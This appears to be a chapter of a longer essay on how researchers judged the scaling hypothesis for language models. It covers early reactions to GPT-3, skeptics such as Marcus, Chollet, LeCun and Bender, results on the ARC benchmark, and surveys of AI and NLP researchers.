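*The Scaling Hypothesis* points out that OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020 without a blog post or media campaign. Journalists who had covered GPT-2 after a briefing were not briefed this time. The paper also appeared in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, which Branwen blames in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* for distracting people from progress in AI. The initial quiet is therefore only weak evidence that researchers had read the paper and found it unimpressive.

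The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who ran a chatbot built on GPT-2 and had written a good deal about transformers, read the GPT-3 paper and reviewed it within days in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (2020).

His first complaint was that GPT-3 was just a bigger GPT-2. The largest transformers had already grown from 213 million parameters to 17 billion in about three years, and GPT-3's 175 billion continued that growth. GPT-2 had arguably been a fundamental advance because people had not known how much a bigger transformer could do. "Now everyone knows," he wrote. In this, the best-known dismissal of GPT-3, he treated Claim 1 as too well established to be interesting.

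He was also unconvinced that the model learned new tasks from the examples in its prompt. The paper plotted GPT-3's score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, against the number of examples. The score rose from zero examples to one, then barely changed as more were added. He had missed a second graph, which showed that larger models benefited more from examples. He added it in a second post, where he was more impressed but did not change his mind.

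His best argument was about arithmetic, where OpenAI had given the model 50 solved sums before each new one. If GPT-3 had already learned addition from its training text, it should not need 50 examples to recognise the task, and he asked what the fiftieth could add to the first 49. If it was instead working out the rules from the prompt, it had a general reasoning ability that would be astonishing in a language model, and he thought OpenAI would surely have emphasised that more. He concluded that the experiment could not distinguish knowing how to do a task from recognising which task to do.

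Nostalgebraist also thought the paper gave too little prominence to one of its most remarkable results. Given a definition of the invented verb "farduddle", to jump up and down very fast, GPT-3 used it correctly in a sentence about playing tag. Psychologists test children in a similar way, and earlier language programs had done poorly on such tests. OpenAI reported six successes in six attempts but did not run a larger trial, though it had tested about forty less interesting tasks in detail.

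He later explained that calling the paper disappointing did not mean the model was. He compared the paper to a report on a superintelligent alien that gave only its score on an IQ test taken while drunk.

In a later review of his own essay, nostalgebraist stood by most of its criticisms but withdrew some claims. He had assumed everyone agreed that larger transformers were basically like smaller ones, but he now saw that there had been no such consensus and that he had been overconfident. He had also assumed that nobody would use prompts as a practical way to give a model work, and he was "blindsided" when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 on that basis. Since the release of ChatGPT, most people have used these models by typing requests in ordinary language.

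### Was disappointment the consensus?

Branwen later used nostalgebraist's title as his label for the early consensus, but the surviving reactions only partly support him. When nostalgebraist posted his essay on LessWrong, some readers criticised it so sharply that he questioned whether to keep writing such posts there. One commenter asked what anyone could have predicted from experience about a model with 175 billion parameters, and argued that without such a prediction the essay was hindsight bias.

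On 3 June, less than a week after the paper appeared, Rohin Shah covered it in his *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of research on AI safety. He wrote that he had long heard people quietly suggest that ordinary training on sufficiently varied tasks could produce general reasoning, and that he considered GPT-3 a powerful demonstration of this. His comment is a favourable reaction from the week of the paper's release, and it suggests that some people had believed Claim 3 without publishing it, though Shah did not say who or how many.

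Geoffrey Hinton also commented that June, joking that if one extrapolates from GPT-3's performance, the meaning of life turns out to be "just 4.398 trillion parameters". The number is 2⁴² (4,398,046,511,104) rounded, and in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* a giant computer calculates that the answer to life, the universe and everything is 42. Branwen's 2020 essay quotes the sentence without explanation, so a reader could mistake it for a forecast by one of the field's founders that a model 25 times larger than GPT-3 would amount to general intelligence. Hinton was quite possibly joking about people who extrapolate. We can infer at most that GPT-3's performance had impressed him.

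Branwen may still have been right about the wider field. LessWrong's readers and Shah's subscribers were already worried about powerful AI, so they were more likely than the average language researcher to take GPT-3 seriously. People with strong opinions also post more than people with mild ones, and most researchers left no dated comment. Much of the discussion took place on Twitter, where anyone who had called GPT-3 a waste of money in June 2020 could later delete the tweet and had good reason to. Branwen may have read many dismissive comments that no longer exist. There is good evidence for his claim that the paper got little attention, but the evidence for his claim about a consensus is mostly his own memory.

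### From the July demonstrations to the December award

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to a limited group of outside users in June, and by mid-July their demonstrations were spreading quickly. In one of the most popular, the developer Sharif Shameem described a web page in plain English and GPT-3 wrote the code for it. The paper had described the same model in May, but now people could try it on tasks they cared about. Branwen had already remarked that the standard test scores would not lead a reader to expect the model's best writing.

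On 19 July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the hype about GPT-3 was "way too much". In the same message he said that the model was impressive but made silly mistakes, that AI would change the world, and that GPT-3 was only a very early glimpse of this. The phrase is misleading when quoted alone, because he expected more from GPT-3's successors.

Yann LeCun went further in a Facebook post in October 2020. He said that some people had completely unrealistic expectations of large language models, and pointed to tests by the health company Nabla in which GPT-3 had done badly as a medical assistant. He compared trying to reach intelligence by scaling up language models to building high-altitude aeroplanes to go to the moon. The aeroplanes might break altitude records, he wrote, but reaching the moon would need a different approach. With this comparison, LeCun conceded Claim 1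 and rejected Claim 5. His position on Claim 3 is unclear, because he did not say how many useful abilities a model might gain as it was scaled up.

In December the GPT-3 paper shared the best paper award with two others at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The award committee called it a "very surprising result". The committee was small, and reviewers read the paper during the summer of the demonstrations, so the award doesn't show how they would have judged it in May. But it does show that senior researchers were willing to put their surprise in writing while, by Branwen's account, others were claiming to have predicted the result.

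### Why larger models might still disappoint

Nostalgebraist returned to the subject in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), an unfinished draft that he wrote in July and published in November. This time the target was scaling itself. He began by breaking the enthusiasts' case into four steps:

1. A model's loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data.
2. It may fall all the way to the limit set by the unpredictability of text.
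3. A model at that limit would have a large share of all human abilities, since perfect prediction of an advanced mathematics textbook requires the ability to write one.
4. Along the way, models become more capable fast enough for affordable increases in scale to matter.

He accepted everything except the claim about speed. He argued that nobody knew whether a noticeable gain in intelligence took ten times more compute or 10¹⁰⁰ times more, and that the most valuable abilities might depend on the last small reduction in loss. The enthusiasts' evidence was that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2, but he doubted that anyone had measured this properly.

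He now generalized his objection to the arithmetic test. A score from a prompt depends both on whether the model can do a task and on whether it identifies which task the user wants. Larger models improve at both, so a rising score may exaggerate the growth in ability. It may also hide ability that was there all along. Experiments by another pseudonymous researcher, janus, supported this for translation. Without examples, GPT-3 often failed because it did not attempt a translation at all, and might just repeat the French. The examples seemed to indicate the task to a model that could already translate.

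Nostalgebraist preferred to train a model a little on the task itself, which he compared to putting food at the end of a maze to find out what a mouse can do. With such training, BERT did about as well on most of OpenAI's tests as a prompted GPT-3, which was 500 times larger. He wrote that either GPT-3 was far more capable than its scores suggested or the enormous increase in size had added very little capability, and that nobody could find out which. In November he added that he had been wrong about the last point, because a method published that March had made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size. He knew of no such test on a model as large as GPT-3.

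He also argued that training penalises a model most for what it predicts worst, so it becomes passable at nearly everything before it excels at anything. In his view, the smallest GPT-2 already showed most of the strengths of the larger models, and scaling mainly removed noise, so that models went longer before writing something absurd. In one GPT-3 sample, a summary of a Harry Potter film has Dumbledore die and then turn up alive in hospital, before the text turns into an inane film review. He predicted that GPT-4 would still make such errors, though less often. He expected future models to be very useful and "banal", and not to be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. They would imitate abstract reasoning more convincingly, but he expected this to achieve little.

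Janus replied that gradual improvement can still produce sudden success when a task has many steps. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. Nostalgebraist said he had not thought of this argument. He noted that it applies only while a model's accuracy passes through the right range. That seems correct, but any task with enough steps has such a range. He had also learned since July that some abilities rose abruptly at around 100 billion parameters in early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of difficult tests.

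Later models refuted his main prediction. MMLU is the kind of test he had asked for, and guessing scores 25% on it. GPT-2 reached about 32% even after extra training, while GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did about equally well on a range of exams before and after its training on human feedback, so most of that knowledge came from pretraining. GPT-2's score was above chance, so a defender could argue that the ability was already faintly present, but by that standard almost any improvement would count as removing noise, and the prediction would rule out very little.

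He was right about prompts, though. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Much of what users wanted had depended on getting the model to interpret their requests correctly.

His record on reasoning is mixed. In his reply to janus, he described his own thinking as a "babbler" that proposes ideas and a "critic" that rejects most of them, and said that GPT-3 could not take back a bad line of argument once it had written it down. He expected that a language model would need a larger system around it to do the checking, and doubted that a transformer would learn to do this internally. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to notice mistakes in their own reasoning and try again. As he suspected, this took more than pretraining, but the same transformer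 turned out to be able to both propose ideas and check them.

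## What skeptics argued between 2012 and 2022

The critics who wrote most about the limits of neural networks had settled on their main argument well before GPT-2. Many of them studied how people think, so they compared networks with children rather than with the previous year's networks. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, gave a short version of the argument within weeks of AlexNet's win, in *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* (Marcus, 2012). He called deep learning "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines". He thought it had no way to represent causes and no obvious way to draw logical inferences, and that it would probably struggle with abstract ideas such as "sibling". He wrote that a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon. He was rejecting only Claim 5 (sufficiency).

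### Rules that networks did not learn

In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) expanded this into ten problems and traced many of them to an experiment he had run in 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers, with one unit per digit, using only even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. The networks could copy some even numbers they had never seen, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15, they answered 14. Nothing in training had required the last output unit to switch on, so it stayed off. Adding units or layers didn't help.

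If modern networks had the same weakness, making them larger would leave a whole class of failures unfixed, and more data would help only if it covered the missing cases. Marcus conceded that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique. He disputed Claim 3 (breadth) because he thought a training set could cover little of ordinary life. He wrote "No training set will tell us that" about how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes.

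Text on the internet turned out to cover much of ordinary life. Marcus had also written that deep learning had no mechanism for learning a concept from a verbal definition, such as "schmister" for a sister aged between 10 and 21. Two years later GPT-3, trained only to predict text, did this with the invented verb "farduddle". Current chatbots easily answer his common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. But networks still need far more examples than people do, which was the first of his ten problems. A child of 13 has heard perhaps 100 million words, and Chinchilla trained on more than ten thousand times as many tokens.

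In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), the cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman and colleagues illustrated the same gap with Frostbite, a video game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. After 924 hours of play, a DeepMind network reached less than 10% of the level of a professional player who had practiced for about two hours. Improved versions reached 96%, but they also needed very long practice. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play and matched the professional after at most 20 minutes of practice. Lake and colleagues added that a person can switch at once to a new goal, such as dying as quickly as possible, while the network would need retraining.

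Lake and colleagues concluded that human-like machines would need intuitive physics and psychology, causal models of the world, and the ability to recombine what they know. They denied Claim 5 for the networks of 2016, but allowed that future networks might learn such structure from earlier experience with related tasks. A reviewer objected that people have years of experience when they try a new game, while the network starts with none. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that the real problem was how to give networks that experience, some of which later came from pretraining on text.

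Progress on the skeptics' challenges came largely from changes in method rather than larger networks. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero, which learns a model of each game and uses it to plan. After two hours of play it did at least as well as a professional human tester on the typical Atari game, though on Frostbite it scored only about 300 points to the tester's 4,335. In 2017 Lake and Marco Baroni found that recurrent networks failed badly when they had to combine familiar words in new ways. In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported that a small standard transformer with no built-in rules of grammar could do this about as well as people after special training on a long series of made-up languages.

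François Chollet, a Google engineer who wrote the popular programming library Keras, made a bolder prediction in 2017. He imagined a dataset of millions of product descriptions, each paired with the code that engineers had written for it. Even with this data, he wrote, nobody could train a deep learning model to read a description and produce the code, and adding layers and data would relieve such problems only superficially. His prediction contradicts Claim 3 for programming and undermines much of the case for Claim 4 (investment). He was wrong, as GPT-3 was writing simple web pages from plain English by July 2020 and coding agents now write whole programs, although these agents have also been trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

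### Whether text can teach meaning

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more philosophical argument. They imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. The octopus can manage small talk, but when the other islander faces an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't give a useful answer because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

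Bender and Koller concluded that training a model only on the form of language "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". Samuel Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, found this convincing if meaning is the relation between language and a world outside it. But he pointed out in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that the argument cannot be used to predict how well a model will do on tasks that consist entirely of text. By this definition of meaning, a translation program that built a rich internal model of the world from language alone could work without having learned meaning. Bender and Koller had therefore denied that Claim 3 could extend to understanding in this sense, which no test score can confirm or refute.

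"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) made one claim that a test could refute. Its appendix reports that GPT-2 failed to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly, and argues that the problem is beyond any pure language model. OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper several weeks before Bender and Koller presented theirs at a conference in July 2020. With examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got essentially every two-digit addition right.

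Yann LeCun made a similar prediction about physics in a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman. He said that he didn't think any text explained that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots trained on text could correctly answer what happens to the object.

LeCun's paper that June, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", doesn't depend on this example. He argued that a machine should learn mainly from video and similar data, and should predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every detail. For a car approaching a fork in the road, it should predict which way the car will turn and ignore how the leaves will move. It could then plan by predicting the results of different actions. He was again denying Claim 5. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, follows his proposal.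 It learned from over a million hours of video, and after 62 hours of robot recordings it could guide a robot arm to pick up unfamiliar objects, so LeCun's alternative also relies on scale but uses a different training task.

### Old failures and new models

Bowman's larger complaint was that researchers, partly in reaction to hype, often implied that current models were weaker than they were, which he called "underclaiming". One of his main cases was a result that Marcus had also used. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted a distracting sentence into passages from a reading test, and the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 75% to 36%. In 2020 an award-winning paper was still citing this as evidence about "current deep learning systems". But the best model in the 2017 study had scored 39 on one version of the altered passages, while BERT (2018) scored 64 and another pretrained model,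 XLNet (2019), scored 69.

Bowman also took a random sample of ten papers analysing pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None of them examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT. The delay mattered because models were changing quickly. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%.

These case studies don't establish how common underclaiming was, but they show how a conscientious reader of the research in 2021 could have become too pessimistic about Claim 3 by weighing the failures of old models against the successes of new ones. Bowman, who was working at a university and published this a year before ChatGPT, expected falling computing prices to keep making larger-scale training worthwhile. He warned that the effects were "potentially catastrophic if not planned for", and that companies would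 stop listening to critics who denied what the companies could see working.

### Two trophies and another one

Marcus published his tests of GPT-2 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, January 2020), four months before GPT-3 appeared. In one prompt, someone put two trophies on a table and then added another, and GPT-2 continued that the total was five. In another, someone put one cookie on each of four plates, and GPT-2 gave the total as 24. Marcus granted that the model was remarkably fluent and usually stayed on topic, but he argued that predicting that a number comes next is different from working out what has happened on the table.

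Marcus described GPT-2 as an experiment in whether a system with almost nothing built in could learn to understand, and wrote that "so far it has failed". He thought it was time "to consider investing in different approaches". He went well beyond denying Claim 5, since he rejected the strict form of Claim 3 on the evidence available then and leaned against Claim 4 just before GPT-3 appeared.

In June 2022 Scott Alexander gave the same prompts to a newer version of GPT-3, as he describes in *My Bet*, a post on his new blog, Astral Codex Ten. It answered "three trophies" to one and "four cookies" to another. He also tried a similar question each time, in case OpenAI had trained the model on the originals. By his count, the newer model got between five and seven of GPT-2's nine failures right. Some of the remaining errors seemed to come from the wording. In one prompt, Marcus wrote that he had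 left his keys in a pub and gone home, then ended with "My keys are now", which suggests that the keys have moved. When Alexander asked directly where the keys would be, the model said they were on the table in the bar.

Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that the examples had improved but the general problem had not. His collaborator Ernest Davis had also noticed that Alexander retested only the questions the old model got wrong, which could exaggerate the new model's progress. These models choose their words partly at random, so a model that gets every question right half the time will get about half of its missed questions right on a retest without having improved. Davis repeated the full set of questions that he and Marcus had put to GPT-3 in 2020 and found a more modest improvement, with some backsliding.

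It is also hard to credit size for the improvement, because OpenAI had trained the newer GPT-3 to follow instructions and there was no public evidence that it was larger than the original. The arithmetic results in the GPT-3 paper are better evidence that scaling fixed the trophy example, because OpenAI compared models that differed mainly in size. A later commenter on Astral Codex Ten reported that new models handled Marcus's reasoning examples "perfectly well".

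A newer version of GPT-3 also avoided some of the original's mistakes. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) gave the original a story about someone with a cold who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 had the person drink it and added, "You are now dead." In 2022 the newer version had the person take a sip to check the taste.

Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given question correctly, but saw no reason to think that either had acquired a model of the world. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of reasoning in GPT-4 within a day. He would probably have won, but the bet set no failure rate, so he could have won even if GPT-4 got only one question in a thousand wrong.

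### The wall of 2022

Marcus attacked scaling most directly in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022. He wrote that scaling laws measure how well models predict words, not whether they comprehend them, and that the laws are observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably had. He also cited results from DeepMind and Google in which larger models improved little in truthfulness, toxicity, reasoning or common sense. He concluded that scaling might already be near diminishing returns.

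The first two points were sound, and Kaplan and colleagues had said much the same about their own laws. The third identified a real weakness of pretraining alone. Developers overcame much of it with further training and more computation when the models were used, though none of these methods has stopped language models from making things up. But developers added these methods to large pretrained networks, which kept improving, so the essay was a poor guide to whether to keep investing.

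Marcus wanted hybrids that combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, meaning explicit rules that, like those of algebra, work on any input. His evidence included a 2021 contest at the dungeon game NetHack, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entry by about three to one. The comparison was fair, but no entry was a large pretrained model, so the result is weak evidence about scaling.

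Marcus also had a good example of a failed forecast by a proponent of deep learning. In 2016 Hinton had said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. Marcus wrote that by 2022 deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist.

### A test built to resist training data

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) designed a test that developers could not beat just by adding data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, because a developer with enough data can train a system to be skilled at any particular task. Each puzzle in his test, ARC, shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, such as reflecting a shape across a line. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts and no credit for a nearly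 correct answer. Chollet was mainly denying Claim 5, but the test also provides a way to check his view that scaling alone produces little ability to handle new problems.

He looked right for five years. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests on the test, reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, scored 76%, and 88% with far more computation. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) puts o3's cost at $4,500 per puzzle. A year after o3, GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher for about $12 per puzzle.

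Chollet and his colleagues have since made two harder versions. The third version consists of games without instructions, so the player has to discover even the goal. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve all the games and that the best AI systems scored below 1%, and ARC Prize (2026) gave the exact figure at launch as 0.26%. According to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% six months later, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, the program that connects the model to the game. The newest results in the table come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

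| Version | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0%, GPT-3, 2020 | 96%, Gemini 3 Deep Think, early 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 24%, contest winner, 2025 | 91%, contest winner, 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.26%, best AI system at launch | 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness; 100%, GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's own |

Chollet was therefore right that larger pretrained models would not solve ARC by themselves. Vahdati and colleagues credit the breakthrough to computation at the time of use, and note that a network with only 7 million parameters reached 45% on the first version. But they took the fall in scores from each version to the next as a sign of a fundamental limit on combining rules, and in early 2026 they considered interactive learning unsolved. Within the year, the contest winner's score on the second version had risen from 24% to 91%,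 compared with about 60% for the average person, and Astra had solved most of the third version.

### Were the skeptics refuted?

In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said his 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. On that reading, he denied only Claim 5, and nobody has refuted that denial. This reading fits what he wrote in 2012 and 2018 but is harder to reconcile with his verdict on GPT-2. Chollet, in his claim about code, and Bender and Koller, in theirs about arithmetic, also denied Claim 3, and both claims turned out to be wrong.

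No single test result does much to refute a skeptic who denies only Claim 5. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that each larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the last, but he added in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters* that even if it did, this would not show that the models were approaching general intelligence, and he was logically right. He also remarked that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer their email or write an article, except to show how well it could imitate one, but that changed soon afterward with ChatGPT.

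The skeptics can also say that developers have since added what they asked for. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra writes itself compact notes that record the state of the game and what each control does. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found this "extraordinarily vindicating" after campaigning for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade, though he cautioned that nobody knows how robust the ability is. He deserves credit for insisting that explicit symbols are useful. But engineers built the symbolic parts into the hybrids he praised in 2022, such as AlphaGo, while Astra may have learned to write its notes. OpenAI has not explained enough about the system for outsiders to tell whether it did.

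Two of the people most associated with scaling also expressed doubts in 2025. In September Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn what a person would say and not what will happen, that they have no real goals, and that they can't learn on the job. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He had not changed his mind, since "The Bitter Lesson" had never endorsed language models. In November Sutskever told Patel that he did not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and is good at little else. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but something important would still be missing. His complaint is close to the one Lake and colleagues made in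 2016, although he now runs a company whose case to investors depends on new research being necessary.

Alexander gave the believers' answer in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, published on Astral Codex Ten in July 2025. He sees no boundary between matching patterns and understanding. In his view, a model moves from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and we call it understanding when the patterns are as deep as those people can match. In 2022 he had bet a reader that within three years an image generator would correctly draw at least three of five odd scenes, such as an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. The best model at the time drew none correctly. Outside raters accepted one scene in September 2022 and two in January 2024, and by June 2025 ChatGPT had drawn all five.

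Alexander had expected success from a model that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different". The generator that won him the bet built a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text, whereas the one he had started with removed noise from a whole image. The result therefore supports his prediction of success more than his view that a bigger model would be enough.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but denied that five scenes amounted to mastery. He asked the same model for a stage with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and two other figures, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander himself had found a more complicated fox that the model could not draw. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. This forecast is better than his offer about GPT-4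 because it has a date, but he did not say how many failures someone would have to find, or how quickly, for them to count as easy to find.

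## Surveys of researchers

Marcus, LeCun and Branwen each wrote for themselves, so we need surveys to learn how many other researchers agreed with them. Only a few surveys between 2012 and 2022 touched on scaling, and none asked researchers about the five claims directly. Before using any of the percentages, we therefore have to work out which claim the survey question is closest to.

### Ticked boxes in 2012 and 2013

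*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the results of a questionnaire sent out between November 2012 and May 2013, in the months after AlexNet's win. The two philosophers sent it to four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI. Of the 549 people contacted, 170 (31%) responded. The response rate ranged from 10% in the Greek association to 65% at the AGI conferences, which supplied 72 of the responses.

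They asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose any number of 17 options. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%. Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that combine memory, reasoning and other faculties in one system) and algorithms taken from neuroscience each got 42.0%. Artificial neural networks came fourth with 39.6%, faster computing hardware fifth with 37.3%, and large-scale datasets sixth with 35.5%. Then-unknown methods got 32.5%, and logic-based systems 21.3%.

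The ingredients of scaling thus had respectable support but were not the favourites. The scaling hypothesis combines them, however, and Müller and Bostrom don't report how many people ticked all three. The share was at most 35.5%, and the published figures are consistent with zero. Müller and Bostrom also found no relevant correlation between the approaches people ticked and the dates they gave for human-level AI, so those who favoured neural networks or hardware apparently did not expect it much sooner than anyone else.

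I would not put much weight on the exact order.

Müller and Bostrom included the question mainly to make respondents think about what human-level AI involves before they were asked when it would arrive, and they call the options "not of much significance". Some respondents may also have answered carelessly, since 17.8% chose the option that no method would ever contribute, but only 4.1% said that the chance of human-level AI would never reach 50%.

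### How much credit researchers gave to hardware and data

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed a group much closer to the work, contacting everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views on it would not be more likely to answer.

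AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account from the research group that ran the survey, gives the wording of five questions about the causes of progress. In one, respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made if the price of computing had fallen only fivefold over the past ten years, rather than the actual twentyfold. In the other four, they imagined half as much progress in algorithms, effort on training datasets, funding, or effort by researchers. Each person saw three of the five questions, chosen at random, so each question got only 59 to 71 answers.

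The same group asked researchers these questions again six years later. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports responses from 738 (17%) of about 4,271 people who had published at the same two conferences in 2021. Respondents answered between 12 June and 3 August 2022, two years after GPT-3 and a few months before ChatGPT.

| What respondents imagined | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
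|---|---|---|
| Computing gets 5 times cheaper instead of 20 times | 50% | 60% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |
| Half as much effort on training datasets | 40% | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 25% |

A fivefold fall in price is about half of a twentyfold fall on a logarithmic scale, so the hardware and algorithm questions are roughly comparable. The typical machine learning researcher in 2016 therefore already gave cheaper computing as much credit as new ideas. This fits the evidence that Claim 1 (gains) was a common view by then. It is weaker evidence about the other claims, because the questions were about past progress and not about whether the same causes would keep working.

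The answers are also rough. If each input contributed separately, halving all of them would reduce progress by only half, yet the 2016 medians for hardware, algorithms and data alone add up to 140%. Respondents may have thought that the inputs depend on one another, since a new algorithm is of little use without a computer fast enough to run it. They may also have exaggerated the importance of whichever input they were asked about. The 2016 hardware question gave 75% and 20% as sample answers, while the data question gave only 20%, which could explain part of the difference in answers.

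By 2022 the medians for hardware and data had each risen by ten points, and the median for algorithms had not changed. This is weak evidence of a shift toward scaling, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump by ten points when only a few people change their answers. The median for funding fell slightly, so there is no sign of growing enthusiasm for Claim 4 (investment).

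The forecasts in the same two surveys changed even less. In 2016 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061, that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In 2022 it was 37 years, or 2059. The date had moved only two years earlier, although GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling laws had all appeared between the surveys. If many researchers had come to believe Claim 5 (sufficiency), the date should have moved further. But these numbers depend heavily on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked some of the 2016 respondents about automating every occupation rather than every task, the answer was 122 years instead of 45.

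Researchers' forecasts for particular tasks suggest what they were missing. In 2016 they gave even odds that a program could write a good high-school history essay by early 2026, but some schools were already blocking ChatGPT in January 2023 for fear that pupils would hand in its work. They did not expect machines to routinely prove publishable theorems until about 2059, but by late 2026 AI systems had helped to settle major open problems in mathematics. They were too optimistic about laundry, which they expected a robot to fold as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about the start of 2022, when no robot could. Of these tasks, the ones where they underestimated progress involve text and symbols, where Claim 3 (breadth) turned out to matter most.

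AI Impacts noted that forecasts of human-level AI in the 2016 survey varied enormously among researchers, yet more than half of respondents thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher about the date. Many of them were evidently wrong about what their colleagues thought.

### What language researchers thought in mid-2022

In May and June 2022, another group set out to measure this kind of error by surveying researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. In the survey, published as *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022), respondents said whether they agreed with each of 32 disputed statements and then guessed how many of their colleagues would. The team included Samuel Bowman, who had complained about underclaiming the year before.

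The team aimed the survey at everyone who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main conferences and journals in the previous three years. They estimated that 6,323 people qualified, of whom 327, or about 5%, completed it. The team advertised the survey on Twitter, on mailing lists and at a conference, so respondents largely selected themselves. Of the 327, 73% worked in universities and 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's professional association who lived there.

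The survey offered no neutral answer. The percentages below combine "agree" and "weakly agree" and leave out respondents who took no side. For the guesses, respondents chose one of five bands, such as 20–40%, and the team averaged the midpoints.

| Statement, in short | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
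| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| Some important problems will require representations based on linguistic theory | 50% | 38% |
| Some important problems will require strong built-in assumptions designed by experts | 51% | 37% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

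In full, the scaling statement is that larger versions of methods the field already had would be enough, for practical purposes, to handle every important real-world use of NLP, if developers could draw on as much compute and data as might become available by 2100. A respondent who thought scaling would leave even one important problem unsolved therefore had reason to disagree. A researcher could expect larger models to improve smoothly and gain many new abilities (Claims 1 to 3) and still disagree, for example because they doubted that models would ever translate contracts so reliably that no lawyer needed to check them.

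The statement is close to Claim 5, but it covers only language. It also assumes ample resources, so someone whose only doubt was that scaling would be slow or expensive should have agreed with it. Michael and colleagues didn't ask about Claims 1 to 3, so we can't infer from the 17% figure that the other 83% of researchers doubted those claims. They chose statements that people publicly disagreed about, and they may have left out Claim 1 because hardly anyone disputed it.

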